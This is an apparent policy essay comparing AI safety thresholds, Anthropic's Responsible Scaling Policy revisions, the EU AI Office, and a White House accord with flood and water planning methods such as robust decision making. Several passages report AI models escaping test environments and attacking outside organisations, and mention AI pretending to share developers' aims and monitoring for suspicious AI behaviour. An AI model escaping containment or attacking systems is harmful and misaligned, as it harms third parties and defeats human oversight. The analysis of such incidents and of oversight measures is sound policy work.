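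The range of likely outcomes can also be wide within a single scenario. Dessai and van der Sluijs cite a 2004 study by O'Neill that held one storyline fixed and still found a 95 per cent range of 14 to 32 billion tonnes of carbon emissions a year by 2100. The original scenarios for that storyline ranged only from 28 to 33 billion tonnes.

Palacio-Vera simulates the responses directly, modelling people who learn from their errors. Some do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a road they expect to be busy. Others copy, like depositors in a bank run. If enough people do the opposite, a public forecast can be correct whenever a private one could be, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people believe it. When nearly everyone copies, a forecast comes true if people believe it, and the main obstacle is credibility. AI investors may well behave like the depositors,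 but governments that step in when development looks reckless would counteract them.

Gold and colleagues looked for reasons why a party might break a water-sharing agreement. Their method is closer to what an AI regulator would need, but they have tried it only on a hypothetical region.

Analysts can also keep RDM but define futures by the rival's incentives instead of its actions. In the testing example, suppose the government doesn't know how much the rival would gain by racing if the government chose long tests. If the gain is more than 5, the rival will race, and long tests will cost 30 more than short ones. If it is less than 5, the rival will stay steady, and long tests will cost 30 less. The largest regret is now 30 for both plans, so the apparent advantage of long tests disappears. The analysis also shows that long tests fail if the rival gains more than 5 by racing, which is a vulnerability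 in the usual RDM sense.

The government could then look for a better plan, such as requiring long tests while the rival stays steady and switching to short ones if it races. With the original numbers, the rival would gain 5 by staying steady, 3 by racing openly and 8 by racing in secret. The rival would do best to stay steady if the government had more than a 60 per cent chance of detecting a secret race in time to switch.

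## Whether AI safety thresholds can work like flood-plan triggers

A rule that requires long safety tests until a rival starts to race is a small adaptive pathway. Some AI developers have similar policies, under which they plan to strengthen safeguards when their models reach certain abilities. These policies came out of work on AI risk rather than flood planning, and the two fields have had little contact.

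### Deep-uncertainty studies of AI policy

RAND developed RDM and now publishes a good deal about advanced AI. But its 2026 papers on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, mainly take approaches other than a Colorado-style stress test of AI rules.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, come closest to deep-uncertainty planning. They argue that the United States should try to avoid disaster whatever course AGI takes and keep as many long-term options open as possible, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. An analyst using robust decision making (RDM) would then search for the futures in which that strategy fails.

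*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) treats the race as a set of games and works out the players' likely moves and payoffs. This addresses the strategic uncertainty that the river models left out, but the answers depend on the payoffs, much as an average-cost calculation depends on the odds.

RAND has also run crisis exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten of them, in which 119 officials, analysts and other experts responded to a pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus. Girven describes the wider programme as 52 two-hour sessions using nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 people per session. The exercises are a good way to learn how officials might react, which is very hard to simulate. But 52 sessions are too few to rank plans as the Bureau of Reclamation did with 1,200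 futures.

Outside RAND, *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that regulators face deep uncertainty and should be able to act early, scale up their response and adjust it quickly. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) cites a standard DMDU handbook and RAND's guide to RDM, so some researchers in the field know about the methods. A full RDM study of AI policy, with named options, hundreds of futures and a regret or robustness score, may exist, but no government decision appears to be based on one.

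It would be useful in debates about AGI, where Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, want to turn polarized arguments into concrete strategies. A break-even probability did this on a small scale for the invented town by letting council members who disagreed about the future all reject the large plan.

### If-then commitments as signposts and triggers

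*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Holden Karnofsky, Carnegie Endowment, 2024) describes promises by AI developers to have particular safeguards ready if a model reaches a particular level of capability. Karnofsky's follow-up that December included a promise to delay the model if the safeguards aren't ready. For example, if a model could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a chemical weapon, its developer would need filters that reliably block such requests.

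In flood-planning terms, the capability is the signpost, the level X is the trigger and Y is the action. As with flood plans, the appeal is that someone who expects dangerous models next year and someone who expects them in 2040 can sign the same commitment without either accepting the other's forecast.

Karnofsky helped the evaluator METR develop the idea and pitch it to developers in 2023. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he recalls that one goal was to pressure companies to work on safeguards, since a company that couldn't train its next model without them would have a strong reason to develop them quickly. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta later published their own frameworks.

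Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a good policy to compare with the Thames plan because Anthropic keeps a public record of changes to it. The table compares the policy's threshold for automated research with the replacement of the Thames Barrier.

| | Thames Barrier | Anthropic's automated research threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Signpost | Sea level | Pace at which its models improve |
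| Limit or trigger | The Barrier no longer protects against a 1-in-1,000-year storm tide | Twice the earlier pace, observed or expected, plausibly because AI is doing the research |
| Lead time | 30 years | None stated |
| Action | Choose a successor by 2040 and have it working by 2070 | Security projects, full logging of AI development, alignment tests, published risk reports |
| Who checks | The Environment Agency, every five years | The chief executive and a designated officer, with outside reviewers in some cases |

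Anthropic defines a doubling as a year in which its models improve as much as they would have in two years at the earlier pace. In its example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain, so a year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold gain. A company also reaches the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

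Anthropic does most of the checking itself. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve each risk report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust have to approve it too, but only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models pose anyway. The Environment Agency also reviews its own plan, but outsiders can check its tide gauge readings.

### How early the trigger has to be

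Where to set a trigger depends on how fast the signpost changes during the lead time. The first formula below applies if the signpost rises steadily by r a year and the lead time is L years. The second applies if it doubles every d months and the lead time is L months.

$$\text{trigger} = \text{limit} - rL \qquad\qquad \text{trigger} = \text{limit} \times 2^{-L/d}$$

If the sea rises 1 centimetre a year and a wall takes 20 years to build, a limit of 100 centimetres needs a trigger at 80. If an AI capability doubles every six months and a rule takes two years to come into effect, the capability will double four times in that period, so the trigger has to be at one sixteenth of the limit.

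The best-known measure that behaves this way is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the time a human expert needs for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. In the original estimates, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Progress has since sped up. METR estimates that the pace at Anthropic has doubled, which might mean the horizon now doubles about every 3.5 months, but this is a rough guess because METR based its estimate on other measures.

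The lead times here come from real laws. California's SB 53, a transparency law for developers of advanced AI, was introduced in January 2025 and took effect about a year later, in January 2026. The process took nearly two years if counted from February 2024, when an earlier bill that the governor vetoed was introduced. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models 63 months later, in August 2026.

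To make the calculation concrete, suppose the limit is a model that can do a working month (160 hours) of expert labour. Nobody has shown that danger begins at that level.

| Lead time | Trigger if horizons double every 7 months | Trigger if they double every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months (SB 53 alone) | 49 hours | 15 hours |
| 24 months (SB 53 and the vetoed bill) | 15 hours | 83 minutes |
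| 63 months (EU AI Act) | 19 minutes | 2 seconds |

OpenAI's GPT-5 had already passed the three shortest triggers by August 2025, when METR put it at about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so it can't reliably tell when a model reaches the 49-hour trigger. The 15-hour triggers fall just below that limit. METR added the warning in May 2026, on the same day as its result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

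The calculation is also much more sensitive to errors for AI than for floods. If the sea rises 10 per cent faster or slower than expected, the flood trigger moves to 78 or 82 centimetres. With a 24-month lead time and a doubling time of 3.5 months, the AI trigger should be 1/116 of the limit. If the doubling time is 10 per cent shorter or longer, the trigger moves to 1/197 or 1/75 of the limit.

Time-horizon estimates offer roughly that precision. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons were less certain, because a systematic error in the human completion times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that large would change the warning time by about eight months at the slower pace of doubling and four at the faster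 one. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest.

A doubling of the time horizon may not always represent the same improvement, either. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a regulator set a trigger at 19 minutes, models would probably pass it quickly. Time horizons also mostly cover software, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a trigger for biological weapons would need a different measure.

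The best way around these problems is to shorten the lead time. A legislature could pass a law now that takes effect only when models cross a threshold, so most of the 12 or 63 months would have passed before anyone needed the rule. The Environment Agency is taking the same approach by securing land for a barrier it may not build.

Companies can move faster still. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways round its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, who earn rewards for doing so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished on 6 October, about seven and a half months later and ahead of its January 2027 target. For a safeguard that takes that long, the trigger would be at 48 per cent of the limit if capabilities double every seven months, and at 23 per cent if they double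 every 3.5 months. Both triggers are workable, but this was one project, and Anthropic's plans for security against the world's best-resourced attackers will presumably take longer.

### Eight revisions in three years

The Environment Agency has kept the heights of its walls fixed and changed the dates, while Anthropic has repeatedly changed its thresholds and what they require, publishing eight revisions between September 2023 and July 2026.

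Anthropic's 2023 policy included something very like the lead-time calculation. It set a sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold, measured in effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips. At the ninefold yearly gain in Anthropic's own example, the buffer would have given about ten months' warning, or five at double the pace. Anthropic dropped it in October 2024, saying the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be, and instead asked its researchers for informal estimates of future progress. That reason is fair, but the Environment Agency was also very unsure about sea level, and it still published a number and later corrected it.

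Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in the same revision and split it in two the following March. It reworked the definition again in April and July 2026. The July version excludes the case in which AI greatly speeds up the company's research but other factors slow it down by as much. Anthropic's reasoning is that the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration, and in this case the overall pace stays the same.

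The new definition makes sense, but its timing is awkward. It took effect on 8 July, and METR later judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had crossed the threshold. There is no evidence that Anthropic changed the definition to avoid crossing it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold hadn't been crossed by then. But a trigger is weaker if the regulated company can redefine it a week before an assessment.

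### Dropping the promise to pause

The biggest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* to separate what it plans to do by itself from stronger measures that it recommends for the whole industry but won't promise to follow alone. Under an earlier version, the company could deploy or store a model only if the model was well short of the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the old policy as including a commitment to pause.

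Anthropic argues that if one developer stops while others carry on, the least careful companies will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do useful safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". London doesn't have this problem, because spending money on flood walls doesn't make the sea rise faster.

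The critics' main complaint is about trust. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical essay, asks how far Anthropic broke its promises and how much it benefited from people relying on them. Karnofsky, who has since joined the company, supported the change and thinks the earlier strategy of making specific commitments was a mistake.

Readers who discussed *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* disagreed about whether if-then commitments had implied that a company would pause alone. One pointed out that Karnofsky's 2024 article had discussed escape clauses and relied mainly on government action. Another thought it would be strange to read a promise to delay "if needed" as applying only when rivals also delayed. Whatever the article implied, Anthropic's own policy did contain the commitment, so the critics are right that the company withdrew a real promise. Whether keeping it would have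 made the world safer depends on how rivals would have responded.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* makes a more radical criticism. It asks what thresholds people would have written in 2020, and suggests that one would have been AI pretending to share its developers' aims. Models have now done or nearly done the things on its list, so it argues that companies should pause. But some early thresholds may have been too low. Anthropic decided in 2024 that the level of autonomy it had first chosen as a trigger didn't call for stronger safeguards after all. People who suspect that companies will explain away every threshold as they reach it will find that example worrying.

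Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. One is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The other is when all its serious competitors can show that their risks are contained and Anthropic can't yet match them. If several companies are close together and one of them is careless, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause. Anthropic thinks a race against careless rivals is likely enough that it should prepare for one.

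Conditional promises can work. In 2017, Mexico agreed to save more Colorado River water if the US states did the same, and two years later they did. But each side could see the level of Lake Mead and measure the other's deliveries. AI developers would need a similar way to check one another's safeguards before they could rely on such a deal.

### Meeting a threshold by expectation

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this conclusion on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

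Zinner traced how the wording changed over two weeks. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. The 10 November version announced the determination and dropped a sentence saying that no current model had exceeded the threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic had published a safety report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, saying it did not think the model had met the threshold but was uncertain. The report is compatible with the determination, since the report is about a single model and the determination is about where the company's research is heading.

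Anthropic's policy allows the threshold to be met on the basis of expectations, which is one of its better features. The Environment Agency also acts on projections, because it would be too late if it waited for evidence from Barrier closures. Anthropic has a similar problem, since much of its evidence comes from "lagging indicators", according to its filing.

However, the Thames projection has a date, so anyone who expects the Barrier to reach its limit before 2070 can work out an earlier deadline. Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them or when. METR saw forecasts for future models during its assessment but couldn't describe them because of Anthropic's redactions. Without a date, "expect" could mean next month or 2030, so outsiders can't tell whether the warning is early or late.

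What must happen next is also less clear. The policy lists planned measures for this threshold. Anthropic finished one of them, the work on finding weaknesses in its safeguards, a month before the announcement, which is how a good trigger ought to work. The others include logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold and would publish more.

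On a strict reading of its policy, Anthropic could meet its automated research threshold without triggering compulsory outside review. The policy requires that review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. The November determination was about expected progress and didn't name a model. Anthropic has let METR review its work anyway, and its plans for the threshold include outside review of its risk reports. It could close the gap by making the requirement apply as soon as it expects to cross the threshold.

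## Which AI governance bodies resemble the successful water and flood agencies

Anthropic decides for itself whether it has met its threshold for automated research and what to do next. A public agency makes the equivalent judgement on the Thames, and public agencies in Louisiana and on the Colorado also control construction money or dams. Several public bodies now monitor AI developers, but most could make little use of a stress test.

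### Powers, money and staff in late 2026

The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal powers. It is part of the European Commission and enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models that developers agree to share. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state's existing emergency office rather than a new agency. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025 to assess existing research.

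| Body | Power over developers | Money | Staff | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Can demand information, test models and impose fines | Part of the Commission's budget | Over 140, with over 40 on AI safety | Compulsory on request |
| UK AI Security Institute | None | About £66 million a year | Over 100 technical staff in 2025 | By agreement |
| CAISI (US) | None | Up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024 | A small team in a standards agency | By agreement |
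| California | Attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation | No dedicated fund | Existing state offices | None, but developers must send reports |
| Company safety boards | Some can delay a release | The company's own | A few directors, helped by employees | Whatever the company shows them |
| UN scientific panel | None | UN support and donations | 40 part-time experts | None |

The EU staff figures come from the Commission's reply to a member of the European Parliament, which Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the office does other work. Four of the six units listed on the Commission's *European AI Office* page deal mainly with developing or using AI, in fields such as robotics and health.

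The next table scores the same bodies on four of the conditions that mattered in the water and flood cases, based mainly on the bodies' founding laws and documents.

| Body | Duty to plan and power to act | Money tied to a plan | Deadline or revision cycle | Measurements it can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Partly: strong powers, but no duty to write a long-term plan | No: it doesn't pay for developers' safeguards | Partly: the Commission must review the Act by August 2029, then every four years | Mostly: it can demand access, but lawyers dispute its reach over testing |
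| UK AI Security Institute | No: the government set it up as a research body, not a regulator | Partly: it gives research grants | No: no law sets one | Partly: developers choose what to share |
| CAISI (US) | No: its founding statement relies on voluntary agreements | No | No | Partly: developers choose what to share |
| California | Partly: developers must write safety plans, but the state need not | No: a proposed public computing cluster depends on a future budget | Yes: developers review their plans every year | Partly: the state receives summaries of risks from internal use |
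| Company safety boards | Partly: they can hold back a model, but they answer to the company | Yes: the company pays for its own safeguards | Partly: the White House accord sets first dates but no later cycle | Mostly: they depend on what managers report |
| UN scientific panel | No: it assesses evidence without prescribing policy | No | Yes: it reports every year | No: it relies on existing research |

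None of these bodies does well on all four counts. The public bodies have little control over the safeguards, and the companies that do control them have no public duty to plan. None has a model that rivals accept the way the Colorado River states mostly accepted the Bureau of Reclamation's.

The US government's plan for AI works differently from Louisiana's coastal plan. The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* describes a set of near-term goals, with 103 recommendations at different stages of progress by late August 2026. The president ordered one plan, whereas Louisiana's Coastal Protection and Restoration Authority (CPRA) must by law revise its plan every six years.

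The UN panel is more like the scientists who project sea-level rise than the Environment Agency, which plans London's flood walls. That role is still useful, since the agency relies on the UK's official projections instead of making its own. A body that monitored developers directly would do more. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that Finland, Norway and 20 other countries want an international body to monitor AI safety, with EU backing, but that the United States opposes international regulation.

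### The first test of the EU's powers

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. It can also appoint independent experts and ask for a model's source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. A draft of the detailed procedures also listed model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the infrastructure that hosts them, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*.

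These powers are much greater than METR's access at Anthropic, which depended on the company's consent. But the office has to use them in sequence. Under the Act, it can evaluate a model if the information it has gathered is insufficient, or if the Act's scientific panel issues an alert about a systemic risk (Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic said a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. The office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews story that Constantin (2026) describes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

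Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

If the first investigation opens in December, it will come about five months after OpenAI's disclosure, which is reasonably quick for a new office using new powers. But it is slow compared with AI progress. In five months, METR's time horizon would grow by a factor of about 1.6 if it doubled every seven months, or 2.7 if it doubled every three and a half.

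The scope of the law may be a bigger problem than speed. The AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk, but legal experts doubt that the Act covers them. If the experts are right, the office can compel access to models on the market but has much less power over testing. It would also have trouble monitoring the use of unreleased models to speed up AI research.

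Critics often point to the size of the enforcement team, which Stan puts at 36 people. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) reports that eight think tanks have called for 160 by 2030. To reach that size in four years, the team would have to grow by about 45 per cent a year while competing with AI companies for the same experts.

Still, if the EU team's 36 people worked 44 weeks a year and spent a quarter of their time on assessments like METR's of Anthropic, they could do about 14 a year. METR's took the equivalent of about two and a half people for eleven weeks, or about 28 person-weeks. But METR looked at one risk at a cooperating company. An investigation that could end in a fine would need lawyers as well as evaluators, and the company would have good reason to contest every finding.

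The maximum fine may not deter a company in a close race, either. It is three per cent of a year's sales, or about eleven days' revenue. If breaking a rule would earn the company more than that in profit, it could gain even if the Commission were certain to catch it. The Commission's power to restrict a model's sale in Europe is a stronger threat, but using it would also hurt European customers.

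### The White House accord

The US government has asked developers to supervise themselves. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor or evaluator to check them too, and set up an independent board committee to oversee all of this.

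The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as industry self-regulation with a vague reference to future laws. Anthropic's chief executive called it only "a start".

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published commitments from the six companies (with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

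| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models, appoint an outside auditor, and publish a plan with dates for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls, and try to have an independent committee of the board meet to check compliance |

Setting dates is an improvement, because outsiders can check in January whether each company has an auditor. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Nothing takes effect automatically if a company misses a deadline either, whereas the old rules on the Colorado River would have lapsed whether or not the states agreed.

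The companies can also decide how demanding an audit will be. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment or what makes an assessor independent. A company could therefore hire the firm that designed its controls and give it a narrow question to answer. Desai's company sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules on assessor qualifications, but the criticism is right. Even the Environment Agency, which reviews its own Thames plan, uses published indicators to do so, and the accord has no equivalent.

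The board committees may help, because directors can ask questions that outsiders can't, but they will need better information than some companies have given their boards. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

### Building the defences and overseeing them

The Environment Agency operates the Thames Barrier, the Bureau of Reclamation decides how much water leaves Lake Powell, and Louisiana's Coastal Protection and Restoration Authority hires the contractors who build the state's marshes. These agencies can often carry out their analysts' recommendations themselves. The EU's AI Office and the UK's AI Security Institute have to rely on companies to act, which the Office can order but the institute can only request.

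In the terms of robust decision making (RDM), the difference is in the policy levers. Raising a wall by 50 centimetres has much the same effect whoever owns the land behind it. A rule that developers must contain their test models has an effect that depends on how many of them obey it and how well. Suppose a safeguard is enough in a share R of futures if all n developers use it, each uses it with probability q, and a single careless one is enough to cause the harm. If their choices are independent, the plan works in a share

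$$R \times q^{n}$$

If R and q are both 90 per cent and there are six developers, the result is 48 per cent. A stress test that assumed full compliance would give 90 per cent. Raising the result from 48 to 80 per cent would require each developer to be about 98 per cent likely to comply. The drop is much smaller for harms that add up gradually across companies, where 90 per cent compliance gives roughly 90 per cent of the benefit.

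Water agencies also rely on others to do some of the work. Landowners and other organisations look after most of the Thames defences. But in London the Environment Agency can repair a neglected wall itself, whereas an AI regulator can't secure a company's model weights itself.

The developer is therefore the closest technical match for a water agency. It builds and runs the system, holds the data and pays for the safeguards. Its analysts could simulate hundreds of futures and quickly revise its safety plan. But CPRA exists to protect the coast, while an AI company also has to sell its product and stay ahead of its rivals. A stress test commissioned by the company might omit the outcomes a public agency would care about most, such as harm to people who aren't the company's customers.

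### A regulator, a funder or a finance ministry

AI regulators are a poor match for the agencies in two of the three water cases, even though they seem like natural users of these methods because they deal with the most serious risks. The closest match is the Colorado River, where the Department of the Interior limits how much water states can take. The analysis there did little to settle who should bear the losses. An AI regulator would face the same problem and would have no equivalent of the dams the department operates.

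A body that funds AI safety research or public defences is a better match. CPRA used its Planning Tool to choose among projects with known costs under a fixed budget, and a funder makes a similar choice. It can also spend its money without a developer's permission. The UK institute already funds some work through research grants, although its whole annual budget is a small fraction of the more than $1 billion a year that Louisiana budgets for its coast.

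Finance ministries could spread the practice furthest. HM Treasury influences which flood walls get built through its discount rate, and it already asks departments to test most long-lived projects against 2°C and 4°C of warming. It could also ask them to test projects against slow and fast progress in AI, which wouldn't require access to any company's models. A department planning a large office or a twenty-year training contract would then have to consider whether anyone will need it. The drawback is that departments might ignore the guidance, as flood officials mostly did for years with guidance on real options.

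For the methods as they stand, a funder is the best match, supported by a finance ministry that lets it pay for flexibility.

### Where the precedent fits best

Public spending on resilience is the easiest place to start. An agency could list candidate projects, estimate the damage each would prevent under slow and fast AI progress, and look for those that are worthwhile in both cases. Better ventilation in hospitals and faster vaccine production would probably pass this test, because they help in a natural pandemic even if AI never helps anyone make a virus. Cyber defence is harder to assess because attackers respond to defences. Protecting hospitals may send them to schools, and the analyst has to model that response.

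The real options approach also suits computing capacity. A public computing centre needs land and a grid connection, which take years to arrange and keep their value. It also needs chips, which are quicker to obtain but lose value. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, a government that buys chips five years before it needs them gets a quarter of the computing capacity that the same money would have bought later. It therefore makes sense to secure the site and power early, as with the land for a new Thames barrier, and buy the chips late.

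The ability to evaluate models may be the best fit, because evaluators take a long time to train and nobody knows how many a government will need. In an invented example, a government is planning for the next four years. If AI progress is fast, the government will need a large team in the last two years, and recruiting only after progress speeds up would take too long. Each of those two years without a large team would cost €50 million in missed problems. A small team costs €6 million a year and a large one €15 million. A third plan keeps the small team and pays outside evaluators €2 million a year to be on standby, plus €12 million in any year they are called in.

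| Plan | Cost if progress is slow (€m) | Cost if progress is fast (€m) | Largest regret (€m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small team | 24 | 124 | 68 |
| Small team with standby | 32 | 56 | 8 |
| Large team | 60 | 60 | 36 |

The standby plan has by far the smallest regret. It also has a lower average cost than the small team alone if the chance of fast progress is above about 11 per cent. The main danger is that other governments and companies will want the same evaluators at the same time. With only an even chance of getting them, the break-even point would rise to 21 per cent, which is still low enough that many officials who disagree about AI could accept the plan. An ordinary stress test works here because the number of evaluators a government employs is unlikely to make developers speed up or slow down.

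### Where it fits worst

The resemblance is weakest when a government has to decide whether a leading AI developer may train or release its next model. The company holds most of the evidence, its rivals will react to the decision, and the government may have only weeks. Testing the decision against 1,200 possible futures would not solve any of these problems. A treaty between rival governments is about as hard a case, because much of the uncertainty is about whether the other side will comply.

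In the United States there is also little political demand for such an analysis, because a stress test would inform regulation and the administration prefers to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president welcomed this preference.

### The case for other models

There is a reasonable case that AI governance should copy a field that already regulates private companies, and bank supervision is the strongest candidate. Each year the US Federal Reserve tests large banks against a hypothetical severe recession and estimates how much capital each would lose, which affects the safety buffer each must hold. If the test shows a bank's capital falling from 12 to 8 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, the bank needs a buffer of about 4 per cent, plus an allowance for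 dividends, on top of the ordinary minimum of 4.5 per cent. The regulator doesn't run the bank, but the test has a consequence that managers can calculate in advance. Few of the water cases have a consequence this direct.

An AI regulator could similarly give every developer the same exercise, such as an agent trying to leave its test environment, and measure how long the company takes to notice and stop it. Companies that responded slowly would face tighter limits on how they could use their unreleased models. But banks report their capital under common accounting rules, and AI safety has no equivalent. Banks have also learned to arrange their business to look good in the test. And Congress required the annual tests only after the 2008 crisis.

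Licensing is another possibility. Drug companies must show that a medicine is safe and effective before they sell it, so the regulator doesn't have to forecast the industry's whole future. A licence to release an AI model would not have applied to the summer's hacking incidents, which began in tests. The licence would also have to cover training and internal use, and regulators would need to know what evidence of safety to accept.

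Others would keep the water agencies as the model but build the missing conditions first. At a minimum, a law would have to require some public body to plan for several rates of AI progress and revise the plan regularly. That body would also need compulsory access to companies' internal measurements, including those on unreleased models, and enough staff to check them. The EU already has part of this. It could close the gap over testing by narrowing the research exemption, and pay for the 160 staff. In the United States, Congress would have to create nearly all of it, though it could begin with the outside audits and define who counts as independent.

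The AI Act took more than five years to go from proposal to enforcement, and a government that waited that long for new institutions before planning its own spending would miss the years when planning was most useful. Building institutions first makes sense for regulating leading developers, because analysis will probably change very little without powers to act on it. But existing agencies can plan evaluation teams and computing centres with the money and authority they already have.

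A deadline would be simple to add. Congress could direct a federal agency to write common minimum standards if the accord's signatories had not adopted them by a fixed date, which would give the companies a reason to finish. The signatories have accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the accord's measures into law, but Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.
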